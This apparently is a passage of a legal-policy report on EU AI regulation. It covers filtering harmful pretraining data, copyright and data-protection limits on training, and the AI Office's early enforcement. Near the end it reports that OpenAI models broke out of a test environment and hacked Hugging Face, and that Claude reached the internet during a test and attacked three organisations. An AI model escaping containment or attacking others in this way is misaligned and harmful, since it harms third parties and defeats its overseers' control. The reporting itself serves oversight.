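Criminal law gives developers a stronger reason than the AI Act does to filter out child sexual abuse material, because possessing it can be an offence. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected instances in LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to about 5.85 billion captioned images that developers had used to train image generators. Thiel found many of them by comparing images with databases of digital fingerprints of known abuse material. LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it and, in August 2024, released a cleaned version. Hateful and stereotyped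 text is a harder case, because most of it is lawful and no comparable database identifies it.

### From harmful text to harmful output

To justify compulsory filtering, a legislator would need to show that harmful text in pretraining data causes harmful output, that filtering reduces the harm without unacceptable drawbacks, and that a regulator could check whether a company had filtered its data. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, at least for models that have had no further training.

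*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), an early study of abusive output, found non-negligible amounts of toxic material in the text used for pretraining. Further training on selected text made models less likely to produce abuse unprompted, but some prompts could still elicit it. The researchers suggested that models might memorise toxic examples, or that these examples might be harder to unlearn. That possibility was a reason to remove toxic text before pretraining, but it did not prove that removal would work.

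In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained small models on a collection of about 100 million words, in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. They removed all of those sentences for one model and an equal number of harmless ones for another. Both models did slightly worse on tests of language ability. Removing the toxic sentences significantly reduced bias, measured by how often a model preferred a stereotypical sentence to its opposite. Removing harmless sentences did not reduce bias as much, so the toxic text was a cause of the bias and the improvement was not a side effect of using less data. However, these models only fill gaps in sentences and cannot hold a conversation, and Trhlik and colleagues recommend confirming such results on larger models.

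Much bias comes from text that no toxicity filter would catch, such as harmless sentences in which the surgeon is a man. Words for men made up 2.07% of the same collection, and words for women 1.03%. Trhlik and colleagues reduced this kind of bias by adding a gender-reversed copy of every sentence with a gendered word, which enlarged the collection by about 59%. The model learned more slowly at first but ended up with clearly less bias and nearly the same language ability. A duty to remove harmful text would not require adding text in this way.

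### How later training changes the result

Companies rarely release a model straight after pretraining, so the finished product matters more than the pretrained model. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on C4, a filtered collection of web pages. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, raising the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% across the versions in steps of five percentage points.

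They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which finds the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and shifts the model away from it as it writes. Another was preference training, which shows the model pairs of better and worse answers. An automatic tool rated the models' responses to 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets, on a scale where 100 is the most toxic:

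| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Written instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
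| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan as well as C4 was more toxic than the model trained only on C4, as supporters of filtering would expect. After every treatment, it was less toxic. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on plenty of abuse forms a clearer internal representation of it, so later training can suppress the abuse with less damage to other abilities. The benefit generally peaked when 4chan made up about 10% to 15% of the data. Strong steering made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

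The experiment gives good reason to doubt that cleaner data always produce a safer model, but little reason to add abusive text. C4 had already been filtered with a strict blocklist, so Li and colleagues compared data containing almost no abuse with data containing a great deal of it. A lightly filtered web collection would fall somewhere in between. The treatments also have to stay in place, because the model trained on 4chan is the more toxic one if anyone can download it and remove them.

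Filtering pretraining data did not, on its own, make models comply with fewer harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. They trained every model to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on maths problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. After this, a model pretrained on unfiltered data complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while one pretrained only on text rated 0 complied with 43.8%.

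The rate fell when the researchers replaced harmful text instead of just removing it. Rewriting mildly unsafe passages with explanations and context lowered the rate to 33.6%. Adding example refusals based on the worst passages lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. When they also marked unsafe passages with a special token and steered the finished model away from text associated with that token, the rate was about 8%.

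The increase from 38.8% to 43.8% is only weak evidence against ordinary filters, because the strictest selection also excluded mildly unsafe text that a hate speech filter would keep. The improvements from rewriting are stronger evidence. Developers would have no legal reason to do the extra work of rewriting if they could meet their duty by deleting documents.

### Why dangerous knowledge is different

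Filtering has worked much better for specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents relevant to biological weapons. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, which was 8.42% of the main dataset and 9.36% of documents in the final phase of training. Having a classifier check the flagged documents reduced the final-phase share to 4.96%.

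On one test of the unwanted knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no decline in performance on unrelated subjects. The models still lacked much of that knowledge after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps. But filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, as it might if a chatbot searched the web.

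In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested data filtering on medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Filtering became more effective as models grew. For the largest models, it increased the compute needed to learn about medicine by a factor of 7,000. Removing individual tokens did less damage to other knowledge than removing whole documents.

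O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because precise facts about a virus appear in only a small share of documents, and a model that has not read them cannot easily work them out. They see being abusive, or willing to help with a harmful request, as a general tendency that requires no precise knowledge. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the experiments so far. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, filtered models from *Safety Pretraining* did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones.

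The best evidence for filtering therefore concerns weapons, which signatories of the Code must already assess as a specified systemic risk. *Deep Ignorance* does not prove that removing racist text makes a model durably less racist.

### What a filter removes by mistake

Running a filter takes little compute. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the compute for training the model. The greater drawback is that a filter also removes harmless text.

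Suppose that the Californian company has one billion documents, of which 1% are toxic. Its classifier catches 90% of the toxic documents and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

| | Toxic documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10 million | 990 million |
| Removed | 9 million | 49.5 million |
| Kept | 1 million | 940.5 million |

The filter cuts the share of toxic documents from 1% to about 0.11%, but 85% of the documents it removes are harmless, because harmless documents were far more common to begin with. The false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for toxic documents to make up even half of those removed.

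Losing 5% of the harmless documents might not matter much if the errors were random. But suppose that 20 million of the documents are in one dialect, and that 1% of them are toxic, the same rate as in the rest of the collection. If the classifier mistakes the dialect's informal words for abuse and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless documents, it removes 3.96 million of them, instead of the 990,000 it would remove at a 5% error rate. Only about 4% of the dialect documents it removes are toxic. The dialect's share of the whole collection falls from 2% to about 1.7%.

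Real filters have made larger errors. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined the C4 dataset, whose makers had removed every page containing a word on a blocklist. They estimated that this removed 42% of documents in African American English but only 6.2% of documents in the English associated with white Americans. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) note in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* that such blocklists also remove harmless text by queer people and sex educators.

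Their own audit covered four filters, including the word list used for C4. They took 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged and counted how many each filter had flagged. The word list had flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people, against 48.5% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. It had flagged 61.4% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. Another filter, a list of slurs, flagged sentences about transgender people less often than sentences about people who are not transgender, 3.5% against 5.7%. These percentages do not show how likely a filter is to remove an ordinary sentence about a transgender person, because they leave out every sentence that all four filters passed.

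Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences from the audit and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. That figure probably overstates the usual error rate, since the researchers chose many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them.

A model trained on less text by and about a group may understand that group less well. A filtering duty could therefore leave speakers of a dialect with a worse chatbot, even though it would be partly meant to protect them from abuse. According to Li and colleagues, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2023) also found that filtering for toxicity weakened models' ability to recognise toxic text and lowered their scores on most kinds of question answering. Weaker recognition of toxic text is a serious drawback if a platform wants to use the model to moderate hate speech.

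### Whether a regulator could check

Many developers filter their data but publish little about how. *Command A* (2025), a report on a model from the Canadian company Cohere, states that the company removed websites known for child sexual exploitation or sexual content, then used a classifier to remove low-quality text, including more sexual content. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filtering of sexual and other "not safe for work" content and of sensitive personal data, and promises more tailored detection of individual harms in future. Neither passage gives the amount removed or an error rate. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the public statements from leading developers explained precisely what the developers had filtered, how much of it, or how well the filter worked.

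A regulator with access to the data could learn a lot from a small sample. If the Californian company had used the filter in the example, 10,000 random documents from the data it kept would include about 11 toxic ones, compared with about 100 without filtering. A sample of 1,000 removed documents would include about 154 toxic ones and 846 that the company should have kept.

The difficulty is agreeing on what counts as toxic. If the regulator's reviewers found every toxic document but also misjudged 1% of the harmless ones as toxic, they would report about 110 toxic documents in the filtered sample. A company that had filtered well would then appear not to have filtered at all. Such errors are likely. The two students in the audit by Stranisci and colleagues disagreed about 15% of the sentences, though these were unusually difficult.

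Compliance would be hard to check even if the duty covered only illegal text, because hate speech law differs between member states and whether a statement is illegal often depends on who said it, where and why. A regulator could check much more reliably whether a company had compared its images with databases of known abuse material.

The AI Office does not look for particular content in the training data when it checks a public summary. To enforce a filtering duty, it would need a legal definition of the text to remove, a permitted error rate and a way to confirm that the documents it received were the ones the company used.

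### Filtering compared with other duties

Requiring filtering by law makes the most sense when later safeguards cannot do the same job. Once a company has published an open model, anyone can train away its refusals, and the company can no longer monitor what the model writes. Adding knowledge that the model never acquired is much harder. This is a good reason to require companies to filter weapons knowledge from the training data of the most capable open models. It is a weaker reason to require them to filter hateful text, since a user who wants an abusive model can fine-tune one on abusive posts.

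A duty on outputs targets the harm directly and lets the developer choose the method. The developer may keep some abusive text and train the model not to produce it, if that works better than filtering. A regulator can test the product without seeing any training data. The 2026 ban on fake intimate images works largely this way. But legislators would have to decide which outputs to forbid, and a general ban on demeaning text would restrict much lawful expression.

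Compulsory testing would avoid much of that difficulty, because a company can measure a stereotype whether or not it is illegal. Testing can also find bias that comes from ordinary text, such as the sentences about surgeons, and bias that a developer added after pretraining. The AI Act requires model providers to test only for systemic risks, which may not include discrimination. A duty to test every general-purpose model for bias, including in dialects and realistic tasks, would fit the evidence better than a duty to filter. Its main weakness is that companies can train their models to do well on known tests.

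Better disclosure would be the least burdensome option and could begin with section 3.2 of the template. The Commission could ask what kinds of text a company filtered, what share of its documents it removed, and how often the filter was wrong in each main language and dialect. None of this would reveal a company's sources or the mix of its data. A company with a bad filter could still comply, but researchers could at least see whether it had removed 5% or 40% of the harmless text in a dialect.

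## Copyright and data protection limits on pretraining data

The AI Act lets a developer pretrain a model on hateful forums, but copyright and data protection law, both older than the Act, can require the developer to leave text out. Copyright law protects whoever holds the rights in a text, and data protection law protects the people the text describes. Whether the text is harmful matters little under either law. A company may therefore have to exclude a newspaper's investigation into racist forums even though it can train on the forums themselves.

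### The text and data mining exception

To pretrain its model, the Californian company downloads web pages, stores them and turns them into tokens. This makes copies, and copying a protected work normally requires the rightsholder's permission. Copyright covers almost any original writing, including forum posts and racist essays, until 70 years after the author's death.

Directive 2019/790 allows copying for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as "patterns, trends and correlations". Article 3 allows this for research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries, that carry out scientific research, and rightsholders cannot opt out. Article 4 allows anyone, including companies, to copy works they can lawfully access, unless the rightsholder has opted out by expressly reserving their rights.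 For material online, the reservation should be machine-readable.

Many websites opt out with robots.txt, a file listing the pages that crawlers should not visit. In practice, the website's operator controls this file. A newspaper can exclude its articles, but a forum user cannot use the forum's file to exclude her own posts. The file also has no effect on copies of an article on other websites.

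It is less clear whether a sentence in a website's terms of service is enough to opt out. An article on Mondaq describes two competing readings of the opt-out, as a communication or as code. In December 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg rejected a photographer's claim against LAION, which had downloaded one of his pictures in 2021. The picture agency's terms prohibited automated downloading, but the court was not convinced that software could reliably understand such a sentence in 2021. Language models can now read such sentences easily, so the same wording might be enough today.

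### The copyright policy and the Code

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires every model provider, including providers of open models, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must cover how the provider identifies and respects opt-outs, using state-of-the-art technology. Under Recital 106, this applies wherever the provider trains its model. Because copyright is territorial, a Californian company that ignores opt-outs while training in the United States may breach the AI Act without infringing copyright in any EU country.

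Signatories of the Code's copyright chapter must put their copyright policy into practice, follow robots.txt and other widely used opt-out signals, and accept complaints from rightsholders. They may not bypass paywalls or crawl websites that courts or public authorities recognise as persistent, commercial infringers. They must take measures to stop their models from reproducing protected works unlawfully. A website should not lose its place in search results for opting out of training. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) explains this with the example of Google and Gemini.

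Kyrychenko and her co-authors also take the chapter to mean that companies should not train on any illegal content, but the measure they cite requires only that content be "lawfully accessible". That depends on how the company reaches a page, so an open web page that incites violence against Jews qualifies even if publishing it was a crime.

They are more convincing about enforcement. The AI Office relies on a company's own documents to learn how the company filtered its data, and would probably investigate further only after someone reported an infringement.

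### GEMA v OpenAI

The Article 4 exception clearly allows some copying, but courts and lawyers disagree about whether it covers training itself. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce. The Munich Regional Court largely upheld GEMA's claim on 11 November 2025.

Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court applied the exception to compiling the data, when a company converts crawled pages into machine-readable text. The exception did not cover the training that followed, because the model then contained the lyrics in a form that users could retrieve. The court inferred this from ChatGPT's answers to simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos", without knowing exactly what OpenAI had trained on. OpenAI objected that ChatGPT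 only strings together likely words, but the court considered it irrelevant that the model stores probabilities instead of a plain copy.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and outputs, disclose how much it had used them and what it had earned from them, and pay damages. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the decision concerned only "a limited set of lyrics". OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

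In 2026 the same Munich judges applied this reasoning to the music generator Suno, in another case brought by GEMA. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which loses some detail but still contains the song. Suno had also bypassed YouTube's download restrictions, so it lacked the lawful access that Article 4 requires.

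Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argues instead that training as such is not reproduction, because a model encodes statistical patterns and not protected wording, though he would welcome more technical evidence. If courts find that training involves copying, he thinks Article 4 permits it. His description fits most training text better than it fits these lyrics. Models mainly memorise passages repeated many times in their training data, such as a famous chorus, and seldom memorise an ordinary forum post. The Munich reasoning may therefore apply to only a small part of a model's training data.

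### Like Company v Google

The first case on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice began with an article by Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, which reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini added a 25-metre pool and critics of the project, neither of which was in the article.

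Like Company relies on a special right of press publishers over online use of their publications, not on copyright. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he found that nothing shows Google trained Gemini on the articles and that training is not an "online use" of them. He nevertheless advised that the text and data mining exception allows training as a rule.

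Unlike Bonadio, Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, accepts that training involves copying, but he thinks the exception normally covers it. The Munich court thought the exception so clearly didn't apply that it saw no need to consult the Court of Justice, a view that is now harder to defend. But Szpunar warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. His advice also does not bind the Court of Justice, which has yet to rule and might answer only the questions about Gemini's summaries, leaving the dispute about training open.

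In his view, a chatbot's answer can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot got round a paywall or similar barrier, or if the answer copies the article's form of expression so recognisably that users no longer need the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. He thinks the dolphin summary probably does not meet this test.

The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, had urged the Court to be cautious. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) call the Hungarian court's questions "factually murky" and object that they confuse training with the use of a chatbot. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) criticises Szpunar's opinion on economic grounds. He argues that the opinion assumes publishers can bargain with companies like Google, and that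 no competition authority has found that they can. If he is right, opting out may be of little practical use to many publishers.

Legislators could also change the exception. The Commission has called for evidence on EU copyright rules, and the consumer group Euroconsumers (2026) urged it not to narrow the exceptions for AI training.

Copyright law does little to address the errors in Gemini's dolphin summary. A summary with more invented content copies less from its source, so a false summary can carry less copyright risk for Google than a faithful one. But the summary also made claims about Kozsó, a real person, which fall under data protection law.

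### A legal basis for scraping personal data

The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, covers any information about an identifiable living person, even if it is already public. A company needs a legal basis to collect such information, store it or train a model on it. The Californian company cannot ask everyone mentioned on the web for consent, so it would normally rely on "legitimate interests" under Article 6(1)(f).

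This basis has three conditions. The company must pursue a lawful and clearly defined interest, such as developing a chatbot. It must need the personal data for that purpose, so it could not use names and telephone numbers if a model trained without them would work as well. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest, which depends partly on whether those people could reasonably expect this use of their data. A politician might expect a company to train a model on her speeches, but a teenager is unlikely to expect this use of an old post about her parents' divorce.

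A company can tip the balance in its favour with safeguards such as skipping websites aimed at children, following robots.txt, or removing identity numbers before training. It must also tell people about the processing, though a public notice can be enough if contacting them individually would take disproportionate effort. People have a right to object, but this right is hard to use if they do not know they are in the data.

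Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues, the authority found that OpenAI had used personal data to train ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate legal basis. It also found breaches concerning transparency, age checks and a data leak. OpenAI said that it would appeal, so the fine may not settle what the law requires. The GDPR provisions that Kyrychenko and colleagues list do not include the principle of accuracy or the ban on processing sensitive data.

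### Sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of sensitive data, such as data about ethnic origin or health, and legitimate interests are not an exception to the ban. However, a company may use information that the person has "manifestly made public", such as a politician's own statement that he is gay. That exception does not cover a neighbour's blog post about the politician's illness.

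In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to the whole set. A large web collection inevitably contains both kinds, so a literal reading of the ruling would make most pretraining unlawful.

The Higher Regional Court in Cologne avoided this result in May 2025, when it let Meta train AI on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. It reasoned that users had made their own information public. For sensitive information about other people, it borrowed the Court of Justice's rule for search engines, under which the prohibition takes effect once the person asks for removal. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a developer cannot easily remove information about one person's illness from a trained model, whereas a search engine can delete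 a link within minutes.

### When a model contains personal data

If a trained model contains personal data, the GDPR applies to the model as well as to the text it was trained on. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, because its parameters contain only fragments and statistical relationships. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, was more cautious. It concluded in Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, that authorities must decide case by case whether a model contains personal data.

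Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant. One is that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model. The other is that users could obtain such data through prompts, even by accident. When assessing these risks, the company must consider all the means that it or others are reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

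A low risk of disclosure in a single answer may not be enough. If the Californian model reveals a woman's telephone number in one of every 100,000 answers to a certain prompt, someone who repeats the prompt 300,000 times has a 95% chance of getting it at least once, and software can do this cheaply. That person would still have to recognise the right number among many invented ones. A regulator would therefore want to see results from realistic attacks as well as the error rate in ordinary conversations.

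Whether the model contains personal data also matters to customers. If it does, and the Californian company collected its data unlawfully, the firm in Lyon should make appropriate checks before using the model. If the model is truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect the lawfulness of later use. The opinion does not analyse sensitive data in detail, although that is the issue on which web-scale training is most vulnerable.

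### False statements about a person

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is inaccurate in light of the purpose for which they process it. People can also demand a correction under Article 16. Both rules apply whether or not the error causes harm.

In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only with a filter that would also suppress other facts about him. The authority passed the complaint to its Irish counterpart in September 2024 because OpenAI's Irish subsidiary had become responsible for the service in Europe. The Irish authority was still handling the complaint when its status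 was last reported, in March 2025.

OpenAI's best argument is that a language model produces plausible text and does not keep a record of facts, so accuracy means something different for it than for a bank's customer file. OpenAI also warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. However, it offers ChatGPT as a way to get answers, and users cannot tell from a general warning which sentence about a person is false. Errors can also be far more serious than a wrong birthday. In 2025, noyb filed another complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children, while correctly naming his home town.

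Cleaner pretraining data would not necessarily have prevented either error. A model can invent a crime that appears nowhere in its training text, and it may guess more often about a person if a company has removed most of the accurate information about them from that text. A correction after training, or a web search before answering, may work better.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would make training legally easier. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026. Parliament and the Council appear not to have adopted it yet, so the existing rules still apply.

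A new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. They would still have to weigh those interests against people's rights, and people would gain an unconditional right to object. The European Data Protection Board already accepts legitimate interests as a possible legal basis, so the article would change less than it seems.

The proposed exception for sensitive data would change more. It would cover sensitive data that remain in a training set or model despite appropriate measures to avoid collecting them. A company that found such data would have to remove them. If removal required disproportionate effort, the company would instead have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and protect them from disclosure. The exception would solve the problem that the Cologne court worked around, but the people whose data remain would have to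 trust the company's judgment of what effort is disproportionate.

### What these limits do to bias

Copyright and data protection law can have odd results when a developer chooses between texts on the open web:

| Text | Copyright | Data protection |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post insulting Roma people in general, no opt-out | Exception applies | Covers data about the author, but not the insult to the group |
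| Newspaper report on discrimination, publisher has opted out | Company needs permission | Company must justify using data about the people named |
| Blog post about a named neighbour's illness, no opt-out | Exception applies | Prohibited unless an exception applies |
| Novel from 1850 with racist characters | Copyright has expired | GDPR does not apply to the dead |

Opt-outs can change the mix of text that remains. Suppose the Californian company has 10 trillion tokens, of which 1 trillion come from news sites and 1.5 trillion from forums. If it loses 40% of the news text and 5% of the forum text, the share of news falls from 10% to 6.3%, while forums stay at about 15%. Whether this makes the model more biased depends on the texts, since newspapers also contain stereotypes and many forums are harmless.

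The available evidence shows that opt-outs are common on important websites. Shayne Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that robots.txt files fully restricted at least 5% of the tokens in C4, a filtered collection of web text. The share was at least 28% for the most actively maintained and important sources, and most of the increase in restrictions had come within a year.

In 2025, Dongyang Fan and colleagues trained small models with and without text from websites that had opted out. Excluding that text barely affected the models' general knowledge but weakened their performance in specialised areas such as biomedicine. The researchers did not measure bias, and no published experiment appears to have tested how opt-outs alone change a model's stereotypes or its treatment of dialects.

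There is a little more evidence on removing personal data, though it mostly concerns the tools used to do it. In 2022, Courtney Mansfield and colleagues tested programs that detect and mask names, and found higher error rates for names associated with Black and Asian or Pacific Islander people. A company that relies on such a program could give those groups weaker privacy protection.

Removing sensitive details could also distort what a model learns. If a developer deleted every passage that reveals a named person's sexual orientation, it would lose biographies and interviews but keep slurs that don't identify anyone, because those aren't personal data. This risk is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it.

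Deletion could also make discrimination harder to find. In the dialect experiments, models were prejudiced against speakers of African American English even though the prompts never mentioned race. Deleting explicit references to ethnic origin would probably leave that kind of prejudice in place, and researchers would have fewer labels for comparing how the training text describes different groups. Article 4a of the AI Act allows companies to process sensitive data to look for bias, but a company that has deleted the data would first have to collect it again.

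## Enforcement, complaints and compensation

GEMA could enforce its songwriters' rights in an ordinary court, but only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's duties for model providers. It has had this power since 2 August 2026. By 6 December it had sent many requests for information but had announced no fine or formal finding against any model provider. People harmed by a model can complain to several authorities, but the AI Act gives them no right to compensation, so they must claim it under other laws.

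### What the AI Office can do to a model provider

The AI Office normally begins by requesting documents or information under Article 91. If these are not enough to judge whether the company complies, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, through a programming interface or, if necessary, with access to the source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts.

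Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the company to meet its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious concerns, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers are of limited use against bias. If the Californian company had left its methods for detecting bias out of its technical documentation, the AI Office could make it add them. But unless the Office treated discrimination as a systemic risk, it apparently could not order the company to make the model less biased.

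The Commission can fine a model provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies to a company that ignores a request, gives a misleading answer or refuses access to its model. National authorities, and in some cases the AI Office, can impose separate fines for breaches concerning AI systems. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the current limits, which work out as follows if the Californian company has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and the firm in Lyon one of €2 million:

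| Breach | Maximum fine | Californian company | Firm in Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties of model providers | 3% of turnover or €15 million | €600 million | Not a model provider |
| Practices banned by Article 5 | 7% or €35 million | €1.4 billion | €140,000 |
| Duties for high-risk systems, or labelling | 3% or €15 million | €600 million | €60,000 |
| Misleading answers about a system | 1% or €7.5 million | €200 million | €20,000 |

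The limit is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower for a small one, but the article on model providers doesn't include this reduction for small companies. A start-up that released its own general-purpose model could therefore in theory face a fine of €15 million, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

### Chatbots, hiring tools and national authorities

The 2026 amendments also made the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model. These include ChatGPT, and would include a hiring tool that the Californian company built on its own model. Exceptions include regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts.

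For these systems, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises, copy its records and seal its offices. Until the company cooperates, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million for the Californian company. However, it can enter only premises in the EU, so this power is of limited use if the engineers and the training data are in California. The AI Office can also close a case by making a company's own promises binding.

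The Lyon firm's tool runs on another company's model, so a national market surveillance authority supervises it. Member states were supposed to appoint these authorities by 2 August 2025, but some were late, according to the European Union's amending regulation. When enforcement began, the European Commission warned in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that successful enforcement would depend partly on member states giving the authorities enough resources.

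A national authority that suspects a breach involving ChatGPT can send the AI Office a reasoned request, but it cannot take over the case. The AI Office has four months to say whether it will act.

The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) put the new team at 38.

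### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

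The Commission's Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions covered how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission sent no such request to some leading developers because it was already in close contact with them. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

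The next requests concerned two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet during a test and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The German news agency dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) had reported the requests by 9 October.

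According to Uuk's newsletter of 24 November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

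Any such case would face a legal obstacle because the Act exempts research and testing before a model's release. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubts in October about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies would find it harder to rely on the exemption if another version from the same pretraining run was already on sale, since the Commission treats both as one model.

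None of the questions that the Commission or the press has described concerned discrimination, hate speech or other harmful content. Borak (2026) had reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that safety and security would probably come first. The EU's main case on harmful output, about Grok's sexualised images, is under the Digital Services Act. But when the European Commission announced the start of enforcement, it listed threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale risks that the most advanced providers must address. This suggests that the AI Office could ask about discrimination, although an announcement cannot settle what the Act means by systemic risk.

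### Whether the AI Office relies too much on companies

Three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, criticised this approach in an open letter that Uuk summarises. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about things like computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations, withdrawals and fines where necessary.

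The Commission does not appear to have answered the letter directly. According to Bot Mutiny, Virkkunen said in October, before the letter became known, that the Commission stood "ready to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules. The Commission has also rejected the two companies' voluntary documents as insufficient and appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to advise on testing models.

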